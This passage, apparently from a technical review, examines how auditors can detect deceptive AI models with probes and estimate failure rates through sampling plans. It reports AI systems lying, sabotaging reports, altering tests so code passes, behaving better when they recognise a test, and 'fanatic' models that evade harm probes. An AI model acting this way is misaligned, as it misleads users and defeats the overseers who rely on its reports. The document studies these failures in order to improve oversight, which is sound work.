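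Detectors did much worse on these models than on models that a prompt had told to lie. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest examples left unflagged. Guessing gives 0.50. For three detectors that used activations or output probabilities, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Any such test is partly circular, since researchers can include only lies that they have some way of recognising.

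An auditor can study deception that occurs naturally. An agent's actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence of deception than two conflicting statements. But natural cases have more competing explanations. For example, an agent that alters a test so that its code passes may be repeating something that training rewarded, without any plan to mislead. Current models also may not deceive strategically in ordinary use, in which case there would be no natural examples of strategic deception to collect.

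Detectors trained on simple cases may generalise to harder ones, but confirming this requires the difficult examples that are missing. The probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues seemed encouraging because they were trained on simple examples and still did very well on more realistic deception. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold differently from the method in the paper. Correcting this reduced the sensitivity on a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

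### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be deception. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed this with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are opposites with a rival but always the same with an ally, so a probe trained only on conversations with an ally could be reading either.

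Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 when detecting the true bit in conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. More conversations with allies could not have resolved the ambiguity, because the true bit and the bit the model reports agree in every one of them. The comparison favours the second probe, which had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also contained the true bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

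The same ambiguity affects a common way of training deception probes, in which researchers tell a model either to be honest or to deceive, and label each example by the instruction. If the two instructions are equally common, the label matches what the model actually did in a share

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

of cases where it has a reason to lie, where d₁ is the rate of lying under the honest instruction and d₂ the rate under the deceptive one. With d₁ at 2% and d₂ at 82%, one label in ten is wrong. If the model always obeys, every label is right, but the data can't show whether the probe detects the lie or the instruction.

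In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on role-play. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently said.

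At first each answer appeared with the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character prompt. The researchers then placed the true and false answers under the same character prompt. In a separate test of obedience, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one followed it. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the character's prompt | Correct answer breaks a rule |
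|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false answers to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most of the earlier probes seem to respond partly to whether the model is following instructions. The new probe's training data included correct answers that broke instructions, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its score under the character's prompt is better evidence that removing this confusion helps. Other confusions probably remain. On a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers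 had the character's prompt.

A probe can also detect wording instead of deception. Liars' Bench includes a set in which models deny knowing answers they can demonstrably give. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any probe. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that used exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Probes built from deceptive and honest characters did no better on these than random directions in activation space. A probe built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer separated the lies from the honest replies. It also worked on a second model and narrowly on a third, but failed on a fourth.

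### Harm without a lie, and lies of different kinds

Even accurately labelled examples of deception don't cover a model that does harm because it considers the harm justified. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a small model to be hostile to users on one harmless topic. The "Liar" was simply hostile, while the "Fanatic" reasoned that its hostility protected the user. In the middle layers, a probe for harmful intent flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. It flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, more often than the Fanatic.

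Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic had come to believe in what it was doing. That is possible, but the result may depend on wording as much as on belief. A second probe never flagged the Fanatic's own justifications, but it flagged the Fanatic every time when the researcher supplied the justification. Haralambiev also offers a proof that no practical probe can detect some models of this kind, but the proof assumes that the trigger for the harm is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function, and nobody knows whether training produces such triggers. A sincere fanatic isn't lying, so an auditor who wants to rule out harmful conduct has to label the harmful conduct itself.

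Deception also takes many forms. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

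| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 types for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The last figure is too optimistic as a forecast, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they picked it using half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial examples of a known type, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the best three for only eight. Matching a probe to a type of deception therefore helps, though not reliably. An auditor who measures a probe's sensitivity on bluffs learns little about its sensitivity to omissions, even with many examples of bluffs.

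### The case for settling for falsehoods

An auditor may not need to know what a model intends. Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false claims as lies, partly because users receive the same wrong information whatever the reason. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A probe can be useful as one tool among several even if it detects only something that tends to accompany lying.

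Labels for falsehoods are also easier to check. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer in ten out of ten neutral attempts, and then added a hint that changed its answer. Another team could repeat every step. The label still isn't certain, because a model that sees what looks like an answer key may sincerely change its mind. But it involves much less guesswork than a label for intent.

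The drawback is that falsehood labels are most reliable in the cases that least need a probe. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure a habit such as flattery from a model's outputs and train it away, whereas a strategically deceptive model might deliberately defeat those measurements. But a coding agent's false reports matter to customers even if they are only a bad habit, so a probe that detects them is worth having.

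The way an auditor labels the positives determines what the measured sensitivity means.

| Basis of the "deceptive" label | What the sensitivity describes |
|---|---|
| The prompt told the model to deceive | Detection of a model following such an instruction |
| The answer contradicts what the model consistently says without pressure | Detection of statements that conflict with the model's usual answers |
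| The written reasoning states an intention to mislead | Detection of deception that the model writes down |
| Researchers trained in a secret and found signs of the belief elsewhere | Detection of similar secrets in models with similar training |
| The logs contradict the agent's report | Detection of false reports, whatever the motive |

None of these labels can support the claim that a model does not deceive strategically. Cooney and colleagues consider the strong hope well beyond current methods. The coding agent's logs are probably the best basis for labels, because they record what it did. A pass could then support an upper limit on the share of sessions that end in a false report, but not a conclusion about the agent's motives.

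## How a probe's errors change the number of examples an audit needs

An auditor with a probe counts flags, which include false alarms and miss some failures. Suppose the probe has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%, and the auditor wants 95% confidence that a model fails in less than 1% of sessions. A perfect inspector would need 299 sessions without a failure. With this probe, the auditor needs about 500 sessions if someone reliably checks every flag, and about 7,200 if nobody does.

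### From the true failure rate to the flag rate

A share p of sessions are failures, and the probe flags a share s of them, its sensitivity. The remaining 1 − p are sound, and it flags a share f of those, its FPR. The overall flag rate, which quality engineers call the apparent fraction defective, is therefore

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

For a model that fails 1% of the time, q is 0.6% + 1.98% = 2.58%, so more than three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. For a model that never fails, q is 2%.

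To get the plan's real operating characteristic (OC) curve, the auditor puts q in place of p in the binomial sum:

P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to c.

If a probe wrongly flags 2% of sessions and the audit allows no flags in 299 sessions, a flawless model passes with probability 0.98²⁹⁹, or 0.24%. Plans that allow no failures are especially sensitive to false flags. In *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, Chattinnawat (2013) found that error rates of just 1% sharply reduce the chance of acceptance.

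Collins, Case and Bennett worked on this problem for factories in 1973, and Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, reused one of their examples. An inspector checks 150 items and accepts the lot if at most five appear defective. The inspector may wrongly reject 1% of good items, miss 15% of defective ones, or do both. The formula above gives these chances of acceptance:

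| Inspector | Lot with 2% defective | Lot with 6% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 91.8% | 10.8% |
| Rejects 1% of good items | 70.9% | 4.7% |
| Misses 15% of defective items | 95.6% | 21.8% |
| Makes both errors | 78.4% | 10.5% |

An inspector's false alarms hurt the producer, while misses hurt the consumer. When 6% of items are defective, the two errors nearly cancel, so an inspector who makes both looks almost perfect. But the same inspector rejects far too many lots that are 2% defective. The errors cancel when the true failure rate is p = f/(f + 1 − s), where f is the false-alarm rate and s is the share of failures caught. This rate is 6.25% for the inspector and 4.8% for the probe. Below it, the share of flagged sessions overstates the failure rate, and above it, the share understates the failure rate.

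### Checking every flag

If a reliable reviewer reads each flagged session and dismisses the false alarms, only confirmed failures count. A session then produces a confirmed failure with probability p × s, or 0.6% at the failure rate the auditor wants to rule out. The zero-failure formula gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.006) = 497.8,

so the auditor needs 498 sessions. The reviewer can expect about 498 × 0.02 = 10 false alarms from a flawless model. For small p, this amounts to dividing the perfect inspector's number by the sensitivity.

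A perfect reader could reach the same conclusion without a probe by reading 299 sessions. Using the probe requires about 290 fewer readings but about 200 more sessions, which is worthwhile if sessions are easy to generate and slow to read. An auditor who uses the probe on only 300 transcripts and confirms no failures can rule out a failure rate above about 1.7%, compared with 1% for a perfect reader.

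Animal-health authorities work in much the same way. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from APHIS, the US agency that handles outbreaks of animal disease, uses a formula that assumes no false positives. To come close to that, it recommends confirming positive results with further tests, other laboratories or farm visits. It warns that this stricter procedure misses more infected animals, so the sample size has to reflect the sensitivity of the whole procedure. At 86% sensitivity, for example, detecting a 10% infection rate in a large herd requires testing 33 animals.

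A transcript reviewer's errors also change the number of sessions needed. If the reviewer confirms a share r of the real failures and wrongly confirms a share w of the false alarms, the combined sensitivity is s × r and the combined FPR is f × w. A reviewer who dismisses one real failure in ten reduces the sensitivity to 54% and raises the requirement to 554 sessions. Wrong confirmations affect a zero-failure plan more. If the reviewer confirms 5% of false alarms, a flawless model has a 39% chance of failing the 498-session audit. With both errors, the auditor could allow three confirmed failures in about 1,210 sessions, which keeps the risk of passing an unacceptable model and the risk of failing a flawless one each at 5% or less.

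A more serious problem is that some real failures may leave no trace a reviewer can find. If the reviewer dismisses half of the correctly flagged sessions for lack of visible evidence, the combined sensitivity is 30% and the audit needs 998 sessions. Review is therefore more dependable when the defect is a false report that the reviewer can disprove from the agent's logs than when it is a hidden intention.

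Like other plans that allow no confirmed failures, the 498-session plan can also easily reject a good model. A model that fails in only 0.2% of sessions would have a 45% chance of being rejected. If the reviewer is reliable, allowing four confirmed failures in about 1,525 sessions cuts that risk to about 4% and still gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

### Counting flags without checking them

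Sometimes nobody can check the flags, perhaps because the sessions are confidential or the defect is invisible in a transcript. The auditor then has to distinguish a flag rate of 2.58% from one of 2%.

With this many sessions, the number of flags follows roughly a normal distribution with mean nq and standard deviation √(nq(1 − q)). To keep each risk at 5%, the limit must lie 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for a flawless model and 1.645 below the mean for a model that fails 1% of the time. The gap between the means, n × 0.0058, has to cover both distances:

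n × 0.0058 = 1.645 × √n × (√(0.02 × 0.98) + √(0.0258 × 0.9742)).

Solving for √n gives 1.645 × (0.1400 + 0.1585) / 0.0058 = 84.7, so n is about 7,200. With that many examples, a flawless model would produce 144 flags on average and the failing model 186. The auditor would accept a model with up to 163 flags. If the acceptable model fails 0.2% of the time instead of never, the audit needs about 11,500 examples.

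The best threshold for the probe also depends on whether anyone checks the flags. The next table uses the sensitivities that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured on Qwen3.5-397B, where the unit is one step of an agent's work. The figures apply when steps are independent and the auditor needs to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

| Sensitivity and FPR | Steps needed with flag review | Expected false alarms to read | Steps needed if flags are only counted |
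|---|---|---|---|
| 73.0% at 1% | 409 | 4 | about 2,750 |
| 83.3% at 2% | 359 | 7 | about 3,800 |
| 93.6% at 5% | 319 | 16 | about 7,100 |

If someone reviews the flagged examples, a lower threshold reduces the number of examples the audit needs, because the extra false alarms add only a little reading. A stricter threshold is better when flags aren't reviewed, because the false alarms then make the real failures harder to detect. Before setting the threshold, an auditor therefore has to decide whether flags will be reviewed.

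### Surveys for freedom from disease

Vets who need to show that a herd is free of a disease face the same two choices as an auditor who only counts flags. "Free" in practice means that the infection rate is below a chosen level. The vets must decide how many animals to test and how many positive results to tolerate, a limit called the cutpoint. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, noted that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Their method allows for an imperfect test and a finite herd, and Ausvet's *FreeCalc* is a public calculator based on it.

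Green, in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, describes a search much like the one for ordinary sampling plans, with the cutpoint in place of the number of failures allowed. In an example from Cameron and Baldock, a herd of 265 animals would have at least 30% infected if foot-and-mouth disease were present. With a test that has a sensitivity and specificity of 98%, the vet tests 14 animals and tolerates one positive. (Specificity is 1 − FPR.)

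The number of animals that must be tested rises quickly when the disease is rarer or the test is weaker. In a population of 10,000 with an infection rate of 10%, a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity requires 109 animals and a cutpoint of nine, while a perfect test would require only 29 animals. In a small herd, even testing every animal may not separate infections from false positives. An auditor with a closed archive of sessions could have the same problem, and would then need to review the flags or improve the probe.

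### When the error rates are themselves estimates

The 7,200-session plan assumes that the FPR is exactly 2%. If it is 2.6%, a flawless model is flagged slightly more often than the plan expects of a model the auditor wants to reject. If it is 1.4%, a model that fails 1% of the time has a flag rate of 1.99%, so it looks flawless because the plan expects a flawless model to have a rate of 2%. An error of 0.6 percentage points in the FPR is therefore enough to reverse the verdict, however many sessions the auditor inspects.

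Such errors are likely. An auditor who sees six false alarms in 300 honest validation sessions would estimate an FPR of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Over 7,200 sessions, one standard error in that estimate amounts to 58 flags, which is more than the 42-flag difference between the flawless model and the failing one.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into the limit. They use a language model as a judge to certify that another model's failure rate is below α, and presume that it is not until the evidence shows otherwise. They estimate the judge's error rates from m₁ failing and m₀ sound examples, calculate the flag rate q at p = α, and certify the model only if its observed flag rate is below

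q − z × √[q(1 − q)/n + α² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/m₀],

where z is 1.645 for a 5% risk. The three terms under the root are the uncertainty from the inspection sample, the sensitivity and the FPR. With 7,200 inspected sessions, 100 deceptive validation sessions and 300 honest ones, the limit falls from 163 flags to 88. The rule still protects the public, but a flawless model would average 144 flags and almost never pass.

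Even if the auditor could inspect unlimited sessions and knew the probe's sensitivity, they would need about 6,300 honest validation sessions to keep both risks at 5%. If the validation and inspection sets are the same size, each needs about 13,400 sessions. Feng and colleagues caution that their normal approximation can be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact methods such as Clopper-Pearson limits.

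Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less when the auditor only counts flags, since α² is 0.0001 at a failure rate of 1%. A ten-point error in sensitivity changes the flag rate by 0.1 percentage points, whereas a one-point error in the FPR changes it by 0.99 points. Green found the same pattern for animal tests after replacing fixed error rates with probability distributions, as Johnson and colleagues (2004) also did. Sample sizes grew much faster with uncertainty about specificity than about sensitivity.

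When a reliable reviewer checks the probe's flags, false alarms are removed and the number of sessions needed depends on sensitivity instead. For the falsification probe in *AgentDecept* at its 2% setting, the 95% interval for sensitivity was 39% to 73%. The auditor needs 409 sessions if sensitivity is 73% and 767 if it is 39%. Even 767 sessions do not fully protect the auditor, because a lower limit like this has a 2.5% chance of being above the true sensitivity. To keep the total consumer's risk at 5%, the auditor can allow 2.5% for that error and 2.5% for bad luck in the inspection, which takes about 945 sessions.

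### Correcting the flag rate

An auditor may want an estimate of the failure rate as well as a verdict. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction for disease surveys in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the flag-rate equation for p:

estimated p = (observed flag rate − f) / (s − f).

In the opening example, the probe flagged four of 300 transcripts. If its FPR is 1% and its sensitivity 50%, the estimated failure rate is (1.33% − 1%) / 0.49, or about 0.7%. The upper 95% limit is about 4.1%, even if those error rates are exact. If careful reading had confirmed all four flags and found no other failures, the limit would have been about 3%.

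The correction makes the estimate less precise. Chen and Yang (2022), in *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction*, show that dividing by s − f multiplies the variance by 1/(s − f)², which is about 3 for the probe with 60% sensitivity and a 2% FPR. False alarms also make the flag count more variable. With both effects, at a failure rate of 1%, an audit using this probe needs about 7.5 times as many sessions as one using a perfect inspector to get an equally precise estimate. For factories that cannot measure their inspectors' error rates, Chen and Yang suggest repeating the calculation with several plausible values. An auditor could do the same to see whether the verdict depends on an uncertain FPR.

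If the observed flag rate is below the false positive rate (FPR), the corrected failure rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. That study used a classifier with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94 to find the similar ones among 65,704 pairs. Three false positives among 94 negatives give an FPR of 3.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 9%. To account for this uncertainty, the paper redraws the error rates as well as the sampled papers when it calculates its confidence intervals. An auditor should also include the uncertainty in the probe's error rates, because an estimate of zero may only mean that the probe raised false alarms at a lower rate than in validation.

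### What work on AI judges adds

Researchers now apply the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for errors in both the grading and the validation data. Its variance formula also shows how to divide the validation examples between honest and deceptive sessions. The best split is about 28 honest sessions for every deceptive one when the failure rate is near 1% and the probe flags 60% of deceptive sessions and 2% of honest ones.

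They prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it works even when failures are more common in the validation set than in the inspection set, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. Probe audits normally have this imbalance because researchers deliberately produce deceptive examples for validation. A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, adds the average error on the validation set to the average score on the inspection set. If half the validation sessions are deceptive, the probe flags 31% of all validation sessions, 19 points too few. In its basic form, the method would add those 19 points to the inspection set's flag rate of 2.58%, giving an estimated failure rate of nearly 22% for a model that fails 1% of the time.

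The assumption of stable error rates can also fail. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on answers from two models and measured their quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which equals s − f. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Using the same error rates for two models could produce a confident but reversed ranking of their accuracy. In simulations, prediction-powered inference with separate validation data for each model was more reliable.

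The same mistake can undermine a flag-review audit. Suppose an auditor assumes a sensitivity of 60%, but the probe catches only 29% of failures on the new model, as one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did on Nemotron-3 Ultra. If the new model fails 1% of the time, it has a 24% chance of passing the 498-session plan, instead of 5%.

An auditor might also do better without the automated judge. If people have to label a random sample to measure the judge's error rates, they could use those labels to estimate the failure rate directly. Lee and colleagues worked out when the judge helps, assuming it can grade unlimited examples. If it is right 95% of the time on both passing and failing answers, it helps only when the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. At 99% accuracy, the lower limit is still slightly above 1%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences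 between models' answers, and none was accurate enough to help, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Feng and colleagues derive a similar condition for certification. For the probe with s = 60% and f = 2%, at a failure rate near 1%, (s − f)² would have to exceed about 2.2, but it is 0.34. An auditor who can label a random sample reliably should therefore judge the model from those labels instead of using them to correct a flag count. The comparison changes if researchers can produce validation examples whose labels are known in advance, since these require little reading. The comparison doesn't apply to flag review, where the reviewer reads only the few sessions the probe selects.

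### Using two probes

A second probe can make up for some of the first one's errors. *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Port-of-Entry Inspection Policy* (Young, Li and colleagues, 2015) studies ports that scan shipping containers with several sensors and unpack the suspicious ones by hand. A port can unpack a container if any sensor raises an alarm, or only if all of them do. Suppose two probes each have a sensitivity of 60% and an FPR of 2%, and their errors are independent. Flagging an example when either probe raises an alarm gives a sensitivity of 84% and an FPR of about 4%, while requiring both alarms gives a sensitivity of 36% and an FPR of 0.04%.

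| Rule | Sensitivity | FPR | Sessions needed to rule out a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either probe does | 84% | 3.96% | 356, with about 14 false alarms to review |
| Flag only if both probes do | 36% | 0.04% | about 1,575 without review, allowing two flags |

The either-probe rule suits an audit in which someone checks the flagged examples. When nobody can check them, requiring both probes to flag an example reduces the sample from 7,200 to 1,575, because independent false alarms almost never coincide.

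Real probes are unlikely to be independent, especially if they read the same activations or were trained on the same examples. A long prompt might cause errors in both, and both might miss omissions if their training data contained only false statements. Suppose the second probe misses 80% of the failures that the first one misses, instead of 40%. The either-probe rule then has a sensitivity of 68%, and the audit needs 440 sessions, only slightly fewer than the 498 for a single probe. Correlated false alarms also increase the number of sessions needed under the both-probes rule. If a fifth of each probe's false alarms are shared and the joint sensitivity stays at 36%, that number rises from 1,575 to nearly 5,000.

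Correlation also distorts estimates of how many failures both probes missed. Ecologists estimate an animal population's size by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and engineers use the same method for software faults. Suppose that 100 sessions are deceptive and a reviewer confirms which flags are correct. Two independent probes with 60% sensitivity would each catch 60 of the sessions and share 36, so the estimated total would be 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. With the correlated misses above, they would share 52 and catch 68 between them. The estimate would then be 60 × 60 / 52, or about 69, and the auditor would think the probes had missed one deceptive session when they had missed 32.

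*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) extends this idea to products with several defects per item, where nobody can tell which defects both inspectors found. The method infers the detection rates from how closely the two inspectors' counts vary together across items. It also assumes the inspectors are independent, so shared blind spots would again make the detection rates look too high and the defect rate too low.

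An auditor can instead measure the overlap on validation examples, though this takes many of them. If the first probe catches 60 of 100 deceptive validation sessions, only 40 misses remain for testing the second probe. If the second probe catches eight of these, the 95% interval for its success rate on such misses runs from about 9% to 36%, so the combined sensitivity could be from 64% to 74%. At 64%, the audit needs about 470 sessions, so the second probe would save fewer than 30.

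## When audit examples do not represent deployment

The sample sizes so far assume independent random draws from the lot. Before release, the auditor must instead use stand-ins that someone has written, generated or copied from an older model's traffic. The stand-ins may resemble one another too closely, include too few examples from a small but important group, or come from a different mix of work. The model may also recognise them as tests and behave better than it would in real use. More examples can make up for only some of these faults.

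### Many versions of one scenario

Test writers often produce a large set of examples from a few templates by changing names, file types or wording. If a coding agent misleads the user in one version of a scenario, it is more likely to do so in the others, so 25 versions carry less information than 25 unrelated scenarios. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

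Here m is the number of examples per template. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is 0 if examples from one template are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. Kaur applies the formula to red-team benchmarks. With 25 variants per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. An auditor who would need 299 independent examples to rule out a 1% failure rate therefore needs about 1,017 (299 × 3.4).

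| Variants per template | Design effect (ρ = 0.1) | Examples needed | Templates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 419 | 84 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 569 | 57 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 1,017 | 41 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 1,765 | 36 |

By this formula, a template is worth at most 1/ρ independent examples, here ten, however many variants the auditor adds. New templates are therefore a much better use of the budget than new variants.

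The figure of 1,017 is an approximation because the design effect describes how clustering increases the variance of an estimated rate, whereas a zero-failure plan depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends modelling the clusters directly with a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each template its own failure rate. If those rates average 1% and ρ is 0.1, a template with 25 variants produces no failures 88.4% of the time, and 25 templates (625 examples) are enough. If instead about 9% of templates fail 11% of the time and the rest never fail, the average and correlation are the same, but the auditor needs 34 templates (850 examples). No other pattern with that average and correlation requires more, so 1,017 is conservative for a zero-failure plan. In plans that allow a few failures, clustering can also raise the producer's risk, because a single bad template may produce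 all the failures the plan allows.

The value of ρ is usually less certain than the formula. An audit that finds no failures cannot show whether failures cluster, so the auditor has to estimate ρ from a model that fails more often and hope the new model's failures follow a similar pattern.

Kaur found poor reporting on this point in Anthropic's description of its Claude 2 model. The model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts, so the 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and about half of the responses to one of the four prompts failed. Users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

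### Small groups

Even a random sample can leave a serious problem undetected if the problem affects few sessions. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) calculates how often this would happen in a hypothetical system. An auditor inspects 400 examples and certifies the system if at most 11 fail, which gives 97.5% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of traffic, and 2% of the time for everyone else. Its overall failure rate is 2.1%, so it passes with probability 0.849, and with 1,600 examples it is almost certain to pass.

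| Group's share of traffic | Chance of passing with 400 examples | Examples needed for a guarantee about the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.9% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 62.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 33.0% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.2% | 1,560 |

The audit's conclusion about the overall failure rate is correct, but it places almost no limit on the group's failure rate. If the overall rate is at most U and the group makes up a share g of traffic, the group's rate is at most U/g. With U at 5% and g at 1%, that limit is 500%, so the group could fail every time. To show this way that the group's rate is below 5%, the auditor would have to show that the overall rate is below 0.05%. That takes 5,990 examples without a failure, which only a model that almost never fails on all other traffic is likely to achieve.

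An auditor needs 312 examples from a group to give an acceptable group an 80% chance of passing, and the last column of the table is calculated from that number. If the group makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample has to contain about 31,200 examples to include that many. deVadoss describes this as what a guarantee for the group requires, but it applies only if the auditor samples in proportion to traffic. An auditor who can identify the group in advance can draw 312 examples from it directly. For a coding agent, the group might be sessions in which the agent deletes a file it should have kept, which a search of the logs could find with little effort. No plan protects a group that nobody thought of, and even for a known group, the larger sample is hard to avoid when nothing in the logs identifies the group.

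Suppose the auditor tests 20 groups separately and rejects the model if any group fails. The consumer's risk stays the same, because a bad group still has to pass its own test, but the producer's risk grows quickly. With 59 examples per group and no failures allowed, a model that fails 0.1% of the time in every group has a 69% chance of being rejected. If each group gets its own certificate, the auditor also has to divide the consumer's risk among the groups, so each group needs more examples. deVadoss adds that the groups must be chosen before testing, since anyone who chooses them after seeing the results can make a model look as good or as bad as they like.

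### Clean results on the wrong traffic

Suppose a coding agent lies about every failed database migration and nothing else. If the audit contains no migrations, the agent will pass however many examples the auditor uses, but its failure rate in deployment will depend entirely on how often customers' migrations fail. Kaur makes the general point that finding no failures on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless the auditor assumes a link between the two.

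One possible linking assumption is that no kind of session is more than r times as common in deployment as in the audit, and that the model's failure rate on each kind is the same in both. The overall failure rate in deployment is then at most r times the rate in the audit. If r is 5 and the auditor wants to rule out a 1% failure rate in deployment, the audit has to rule out 0.2%, which takes 1,497 clean examples instead of 299. The assumption fails if the audit leaves out a kind of session, as happened with long prompts, on which some of Google's probes failed. If the omitted kind makes up 3% of real sessions, it could raise the failure rate by up to three percentage points, and more examples of the other kinds would not change that.

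Common safety benchmarks differ from everyday use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. This difference doesn't make the benchmarks bad, because their designers wanted them to resemble attacks, though Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they do. But an auditor should not expect to learn from such prompts how often a coding agent misleads ordinary customers.

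### When the developer describes the traffic

The developer usually knows best how customers will use a model, so an auditor may have to rely on the developer's forecast. That gives the developer a reason to forecast easy work. Suppose a coding agent misleads the user in 15% of hard sessions and 1% of the others, and 30% of its sessions are hard. Its overall failure rate is 5.2%, and it has an 8% chance of passing the plan (132, 3). If the developer forecasts that only 5% of sessions will be hard and the auditor samples accordingly, the same agent's failure rate in the audit falls to 1.7% and its chance of passing rises to 81%.

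deVadoss simulated 500 systems, each with eight kinds of traffic and a failure limit of 5%. In 421 of them the true failure rate was above the limit. Honest declarations led to wrongful certification of these systems 0.2% of the time, on average, and declarations chosen to maximise the chance of passing did so 45.7% of the time.

The proposed remedy is a penalty that depends on real traffic after release. For each real session of kind c, the regulator computes

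S = Σ (declared share of kind j − 1 if j = c, or 0 otherwise)², summed over all kinds j,

and charges the developer in proportion to the average. On average S is smallest when the declared shares match the true ones. When deVadoss set the weight on this penalty at ten times the value of certification, wrongful certification fell to 0.21%, almost the same as with honest declarations.

No finite penalty of this kind makes complete honesty the developer's best choice in general, because the gain from a small misstatement grows in proportion to its size while the expected penalty grows with its square. In the coding example, a developer who declares 28% hard sessions instead of 30% raises the chance of passing from 8.3% to 10.6%. That gain is worth 2.3% of the value of a pass, while the extra penalty, at a weight of ten, is 0.8% of that value. For declaring 5%, the extra penalty would be 125%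 of the value of a pass, which makes the larger lie not worthwhile. The scheme would therefore limit the damage from false declarations but would not eliminate them.

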